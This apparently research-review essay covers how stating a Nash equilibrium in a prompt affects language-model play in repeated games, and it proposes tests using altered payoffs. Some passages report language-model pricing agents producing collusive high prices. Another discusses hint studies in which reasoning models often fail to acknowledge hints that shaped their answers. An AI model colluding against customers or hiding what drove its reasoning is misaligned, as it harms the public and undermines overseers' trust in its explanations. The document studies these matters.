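Kang tested this with copies of Qwen3.5-27B in five games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who cooperated against a defector lost 5 points, and mutual defection gave both players 0. Mutual cooperation still gave each player 3, and defecting against a cooperator still gave 5. Against grim trigger, cooperating is worth 3/(1 − *δ*), while defecting is worth 5 and then nothing, so cooperating is at least as good when *δ* is at least 2/5. Each game lasted at least 200 rounds and then had a 75% chance of continuing after each round.

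The agents chose their moves in one of three ways. Some answered directly, with the model's reasoning switched off. Others first predicted the opponent's next move and then chose their own. The rest used planning, where the model only picked from a list the strategy the opponent seemed to be following, and a program simulated possible replies and made the move.

In one test, Kang counted both mutual defection and mutual cooperation as equilibrium play. All three methods scored 100% in the Prisoner's Dilemma in rounds 190 to 200, over 20 runs. This suggests that the model can settle into some equilibrium, but we can't tell which one from the score. Kang thinks that across the games the model mostly settled into the stage-game equilibrium.

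A stricter test counted only mutual cooperation. The prompt described a strategy of cooperating, punishing a defection for three rounds and then forgiving it. It told the model to "strongly expect" the other player to follow this strategy. The planning agents cooperated in 99.5% of the late rounds. Agents using the other two methods never reached mutual cooperation in those rounds.

This forecast is close to a stated cooperative equilibrium, but it didn't help with two of the three methods. It may even have worked against cooperation, because the best reply to an expected cooperator in a single round is to defect. The predict-first agents were asked which option was best "in this round", a question that strongly favors defection. The planning agents succeeded partly because the program did the looking ahead. Kang reports no result on the strict measure without the forecast, so the forecast's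 effect can't be separated from the method's.

When the agents had to learn the payoffs from noisy results, the planning version reached mutual cooperation in 72.7% of late rounds, the predict-first version in 15% and the direct version in none.

The direct version failed, whereas Pal and colleagues' models cooperated readily without explaining their choices. The models differ, and cooperation is riskier when a cooperator loses 5 points to a defector than when it gets 0. Without a stated equilibrium, models may therefore reach either the cooperative equilibrium or the stage-game one, depending on the model, the payoffs and how far ahead they are prompted to look.

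### Bidding below the equilibrium

A prompt can also name the equilibrium as something to move away from. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, did this with agents based on Google's Gemini Pro. In their main example, two agents bid for shares of a resource over ten rounds. Each receives a share in proportion to its bid and pays what it bid. If the whole resource is worth 2 to each agent, agent 1's payoff is

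$$\pi_1 = \frac{2x_1}{x_1+x_2} - x_1$$

where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the bids. In equilibrium, both bid 0.5, receive half the resource and earn 0.5. If both bid 0.1, they still receive half each but earn 0.9. This is a social dilemma, because an agent facing a bid of 0.1 could earn about 1.2 by bidding 0.35.

Yao and colleagues compared three kinds of prompt. One told the agents to maximise their payoff in the current round only, and they moved to the equilibrium even though the prompt didn't name it. When another asked them to maximise their total payoff over all rounds, they changed their actions slowly, and where they ended up depended on where they started.

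The cooperative prompt explained that lowering both bids by the same factor would cut costs without changing the shares. It set low bids as the goal, advised "bidding significantly lower than the Nash Equilibrium to signal your intent to cooperate", and told the agent to match low bids and punish exploitation. In one run, the bids fell to 0.1 and 0.2. The lower bidder earned 0.566, slightly more than in equilibrium, and kept its bid at 0.1 so that the other might match it. Over three successive runs, the agents' payoffs approached the highest possible joint payoff.

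The instruction to cooperate probably affected the agent's bids more than the reference to the Nash equilibrium did. It gave the agent a goal, a reason for it and a plan for dealing with defection. The reference only indicated how low to bid, and the prompt didn't give the equilibrium's value, which the agent correctly put at 0.5 in its written reasoning. "Bid much lower than you did in the first round" might have worked just as well. Yao and colleagues didn't test the instruction without the reference, or the reference without the instruction, so their experiment can't measure the effect of naming the equilibrium. It does show that mentioning an equilibrium doesn't necessarily move play toward it when the rest of the prompt asks for something else.

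Their other game is a Cournot game, in which firms choose quantities and a larger total means less profit per unit. Each of the two agents earns *x*(15 − *X*), where *x* is its own quantity and *X* is the total. In the stage-game equilibrium, each chooses 5 and earns 25. In the best joint outcome, each chooses 3.75 and earns about 28.1. Both agents started at 5. In round 2 one of them dropped to 4, the other followed, and by round 5 both had reached 3.75.

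When the researchers made one agent's quantity jump to 5.625, the other raised its own to 5, then returned to 3.75 after the first cut back. Cooperation broke down near the end. One agent went up to 4.5 in round 9, and in the last round an agent played 5.25, the best response to 4.5. This partly matches backward induction, which predicts that both agents play 5 from the start.

Yao and colleagues conclude that agents tend to cooperate if given the opportunity. That conclusion is too strong for the bidding game, where the prompt told the agents to cooperate. They print the cooperative prompt only for that game, so it is unclear whether the Cournot agents had similar instructions. With more than two players, cooperation broke down when the agents saw only the total of everyone's actions. When two agents valued the good very differently, each played its best response instead of cooperating.

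### When the players are sellers

Adding up the players' payoffs leaves out anyone who isn't playing, such as the customers of competing firms, who pay higher prices when the firms cooperate. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (Deshpande and Jacobson, 2026), language models chose production and investment for firms. The models saw past results but not the rules of the market. They produced less than the equilibrium quantity, and prices rose to as much as double or triple the equilibrium level. (The maximum is 200% "of" that level in the main text but 200% "above" it in the abstract.) Making a few of the largest firms always play a best response brought prices back down.

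High prices of this kind can be stable. In the repeated pricing game of *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026), most strategies that language models produced resembled grim trigger. Two of the strategies tested were equilibria when both firms used them, with profits close to those of perfect collusion. If stating the one-round equilibrium moved such firms toward it, they would earn less and their customers would pay less.

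## Following a stated equilibrium or checking it

A model that defects after reading "Nash: both defect" may have compared the payoffs, recalled the answer from the many texts about the Prisoner's Dilemma, or relied on the prompt's statement. All three lead to the same move when the statement is true. An experimenter could distinguish them by changing the payoffs so that mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium, while leaving the statement in the prompt.

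### A matrix that makes the sentence false

This game has the same name and actions as the Prisoner's Dilemma, but when the players' choices differ, each gets 2 instead of one getting 5 and the other 0.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |
| **Row defects** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 2 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperating is now the dominant strategy for both players, so mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium. The statement "Nash: both defect" is false, and a player who follows it gets one point less than by cooperating, whatever the other player does.

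The experimenter would run a single round of this game with and without the sentence, and tell the model to maximise its own points:

| How the model chooses | Original game, with the sentence | Altered game, without it | Altered game, with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works it out from the payoffs | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Recalls the textbook answer | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| Takes the prompt's word | Defects | Could do either | Defects |

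A model that cooperates in the altered game without the sentence and defects with it is following the prompt.

The new payoffs should not turn the game into Chicken, where the best response to a defector is to cooperate. In that game, a model that believed the sentence and expected the other player to defect would cooperate, and would look as if it had caught the error. Raising only the 0 to 2 would make the sentence false, because a player who switched to cooperation while the other kept defecting would get 2 instead of 1, but it would also produce Chicken.

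Some models would pass the test without checking the stated equilibrium. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's larger models almost always cooperated when an action was labeled as cooperation, so the test also needs a version with neutral labels. A model that ignores every stated equilibrium would pass too. To detect this, the experimenter could state a true equilibrium in a game that the model can't solve unaided and see whether its play improves. This is possible because checking an equilibrium is easier than finding one. A two-player game with six actions each has 36 cells to search, but checking a named cell takes only five comparisons per player.

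No published study appears to have run this test on language models in a game with a payoff matrix.

### A false count in a communication game

The closest experiment is in *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026), which had eight models play the sender in a messaging game. The sender learns a number between 0 and 1 and sends a message to a receiver, who then picks a number. The receiver wants to match the sender's number, but the sender wants the receiver to pick a number that is higher by a fixed amount, called the bias. In the most informative equilibrium, the sender reveals only which of several intervals the number is in, and a larger bias allows fewer intervals.

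With a bias of 0.12, the range splits into two intervals, from 0 to 0.26 and from 0.26 to 1. The receiver picks the midpoint of the interval, 0.13 or 0.63. A sender whose number is exactly 0.26 would like the receiver to pick 0.38, which is 0.25 away from both midpoints, so it is indifferent between the two messages. In equilibrium, each interval must be 0.48 longer than the one before. Three intervals would therefore need a total length of more than 1.44, which doesn't fit between 0 and 1.

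One prompt gave the sender the correct number of intervals. Another gave a number two higher, which was impossible at every bias tested. The table shows how often messages named an interval from the true equilibrium, as a range over four levels of bias:

| Model | With the true count | With the false count |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84–99% | 9–35% |
| GPT-5.5 | 65–80% | 0–2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27–64% | 0–1% |
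| Kimi-K3 | 20–45% | 0–1% |
| Four models without reasoning | under 1% | 0% |

Only Gemini 3.5 Flash regularly overrode the false count. GPT-5.5 tended to send only a label, such as "Interval 9", that fitted the count in the prompt. It may have been able to compute the equilibrium, or may have known how to divide the range into the stated number of intervals. The false-count test is uninformative for the four models without reasoning, because they couldn't produce the right intervals even when given the true count.

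The false count made reasoning models deliberate two to three times as long. Some may have found the contradiction and complied anyway. Hasani Balyani and colleagues don't print the wording of the hint and at one point call it an instruction, so the models may have treated the count as a requirement. No model can fully follow an impossible count, so the test also differs from one with a payoff matrix, where a model can follow a false "both defect" with a single word.

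Even the true count increased the sender's loss in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias. Without it, the models usually reported the number plus their bias, and the receiver, a program fitted to their messages, subtracted the bias. At a bias of 0.12, the sender's loss is 0.0144 with full disclosure to such a receiver, compared with 0.0496 in the equilibrium. A sender could have verified the equilibrium and still done worse by playing it, because this receiver was fitted to exact reports.

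### Old names on a flipped game

Other researchers have changed the payoffs without stating any equilibrium. Their experiments can't show whether a model follows a stated equilibrium without checking it, but they help determine whether it uses the payoffs in the prompt or relies on its memory of a familiar game.

Ong (2026), in *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models*, gave a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma to GPT-4o and Mistral-Nemo, a small open model. Both date from 2024. The payoffs were years in prison, so lower was better. In the flipped version, the two action names traded places, so mutual defection cost each player one year and mutual cooperation cost three. A player who looked only at the numbers should also have swapped the names. Ong ran each condition 20 times and recorded the first move. The table shows how often the models chose "defect", or its neutral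 replacement, in the standard and then the flipped game:

| Prompt | GPT-4o, no reasoning | GPT-4o, reasoning | Mistral-Nemo, no reasoning | Mistral-Nemo, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the game | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Leaves out the name | 0% → 70% | 0% → 35% | 0% → 0% | 10% → 15% |
| Uses X and Y, and dollars for years | 25% → 70% | 5% → 100% | 0% → 90% | 11% → 75% |

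Ong concludes that both models adapted only when abstract labels replaced the familiar terms. This is true of Mistral-Nemo, but GPT-4o already partly adapted when the prompt no longer named the game.

Reasoning didn't prevent the mistake. When the prompt didn't name the game but still called the actions cooperate and defect, GPT-4o switched in 14 of 20 runs without reasoning and in only 7 with reasoning. In one written answer, it copied the payoffs for matching choices correctly, then wrote that a lone defector goes free, as in the usual game, when in the flipped game the lone defector serves five years. When the prompt named the game, both models reasoned that they should play tit-for-tat, a strategy that starts by cooperating.

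In the flipped game, cooperating is the dominant strategy of the stage game. It means no prison instead of one year if the other player defects, and three years instead of five if the other cooperates. Models that ignored the payoffs and kept cooperating therefore played the equilibrium by accident. Ong's results are good evidence that models can respond to familiar names instead of the payoffs, but a high rate of adaptation does not mean that models often play the equilibrium.

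Adding "Nash: both defect" to Ong's prompts for the flipped game, where it is false, would test how models respond to a false statement of the equilibrium. The version with neutral labels would be the most useful, because the models tend to cooperate in the named game anyway, which would look as if they had correctly rejected the statement.

### Changed payoffs that leave the old answer standing

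Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, kept the action names Cooperate and Defect but gave the game the payoffs of a Stag Hunt. They raised the payoff for mutual cooperation from 4 points each to 6 and lowered the payoff for defecting against a cooperator from 6 to 4. A lone cooperator still got 1 point, and mutual defection still gave each player 2. The models played 16 rounds, and the prompts neither named the game nor stated an equilibrium.

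Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B nearly always scored the maximum 96 points against their own copies. Georgousis and colleagues interpret this as sensitivity to the new incentives. But the same models had cooperated in every round under the original payoffs, scoring 64 points, so they could have scored 96 without responding to the change.

Claude Sonnet 4 with its thinking mode on provides better evidence. With the simplest prompt, two copies defected in every round of the original game and scored 32 each. With the new payoffs they averaged 68, so the payoffs must have affected their choices. DeepSeek R1's score changed much less, from about 37 points to 44.

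But DeepSeek R1's play may not be a failure to adapt. With the new payoffs, mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because a player who switches alone drops from 2 to 1. The statement "Both players defecting is a Nash equilibrium" would therefore be true in both versions, so it can't be used to test how a model responds to a false statement. The test would need to say "the only Nash equilibrium", which becomes false under the new payoffs.

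Georgousis and colleagues also tested the effect of names alone by calling the actions Stag and Hare while keeping the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs. Their table captions appear to be swapped, because the table labelled as the names-only test contains many scores of 96, which two cooperating players can reach only with the Stag Hunt payoffs. If so, changing the names made little difference to most models. The main exception was Mistral Large, whose score against a copy of itself fell from about 61 points to 53 with the simplest prompt.

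Their altered Rock Paper Scissors would work better with a stated equilibrium. A win with Paper over Rock was worth 3 points, and the other wins were still worth 1. Suppose the opponent plays Rock, Paper and Scissors with probabilities *r*, *p* and *s*. The three actions then earn

$$\text{Rock: } s-3p, \qquad \text{Paper: } 3r-s, \qquad \text{Scissors: } p-r$$

All three are zero only if *r* = *p* and *s* = 3*p*, so the equilibrium is 20% Rock, 20% Paper and 60% Scissors. The familiar answer of a third each is now wrong, and an opponent who always played Paper would gain two thirds of a point per round against it.

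Georgousis and colleagues report that many models stayed close to an even mix. Adding the sentence "The Nash equilibrium is to play each action a third of the time" would test whether models follow a false statement, without a habit of cooperating confusing the result. The models would need a random-number tool, because a failure to randomise could otherwise hide which mix they had accepted.

### Hints in quiz questions

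Research on hints has tested whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) placed several types of hint in questions for reasoning models and measured how often their reasoning acknowledged the hint. With a Claude Sonnet model as judge, the rate was lowest for hints that applied social pressure, at 35.5% for one type and 53.9% for the type labeled sycophancy in the study. The rates were 77.7% and 79.4% for two types that involved breaking rules. For one combination of model and hint, the rate was only 13.9%.

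The acknowledgement rate depends heavily on the scoring method. For the sycophancy hints, it was 53.9% under one method and 97.3% under the study's other method. Neither figure measures how often a hint changes an answer.

If a model doesn't mention the stated equilibrium when explaining its moves, that is weak evidence that the statement had no effect. Comparing its moves when it is given a true statement, a false one and none tests for an effect without relying on the model's explanation.

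The percentages don't carry over. A quiz hint claims to answer the question the model was asked, so a model that believes the hint has good reason to use it. But an equilibrium statement only describes the game, so a model may cooperate anyway without having checked the statement and found it wrong.

A model also has little reason to hide that it used an equilibrium statement, because the statement is openly part of the rules. Some quiz hints look like leaked answers, and using those might count as cheating. Models could therefore acknowledge equilibrium statements in games more often than they acknowledge hints in quizzes. They could also do so less often, because people seldom mention that they have read the rules.

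### Tests that give away the answer

Many studies use equilibrium play to measure strategic skill. If the prompt states the equilibrium, a model can score perfectly without being able to find it. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos acknowledge that two of their prompts have this problem. The Matching Pennies prompt also included the line "Tests randomization and exploitation detection," which revealed to the model what the researchers were looking for.

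Other published prompts include the equilibrium on purpose. Vidler and Walsh added it to measure its effect, as did Yang in the horse race. *SAGE* (2026) describes a system for repeated games with hidden information that looks up the equilibrium strategy for the current situation and gives it to the model as a starting point. The model then adjusts that strategy based on its estimate of the opponent. Good results from such a system could show that a model improves on the equilibrium against weak opponents, but they are no evidence that the model could have found the equilibrium itself.

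A model that isn't told the equilibrium may still recall it instead of working it out. Jia and colleagues gave models only a payoff matrix, asked for a row number, and told them to maximise their own payoff, without naming a game or an equilibrium. A model could still recognise the payoffs of a famous game. Foster's lopsided Matching Pennies has the advantage of unfamiliar payoffs, which make recall less likely. Still, two of Claude Haiku 5.5's replies as Column wrongly gave Column's equilibrium probability as one half, which is the answer to ordinary Matching Pennies and also Row's probability in Foster's game.

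If a model departs from an equilibrium stated in the prompt, ignorance of the equilibrium can't explain its play. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's larger models, for example, cooperated in every round despite having been told the stage-game equilibrium. Such a prompt therefore gives poor evidence of skill when the model plays the equilibrium, but better evidence of the model's aims or habits when it doesn't.

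A researcher who states an equilibrium also has to get it right. Pechon-Elkins and Chun corrected a second target in their benchmark, for a bluffing game in which each player receives a number from 1 to 6 and claims to have that number or higher. They had derived the original target from payoffs that the game didn't use. In the actual game, challenging a bluff gains 4 points and challenging an honest claim loses 2, so a challenger breaks even when a third of the claims are bluffs. The error affected only the scoring. If the prompt had given the old target as the equilibrium, a model that correctly worked from the real payoffs would have contradicted the prompt and received a lower score.
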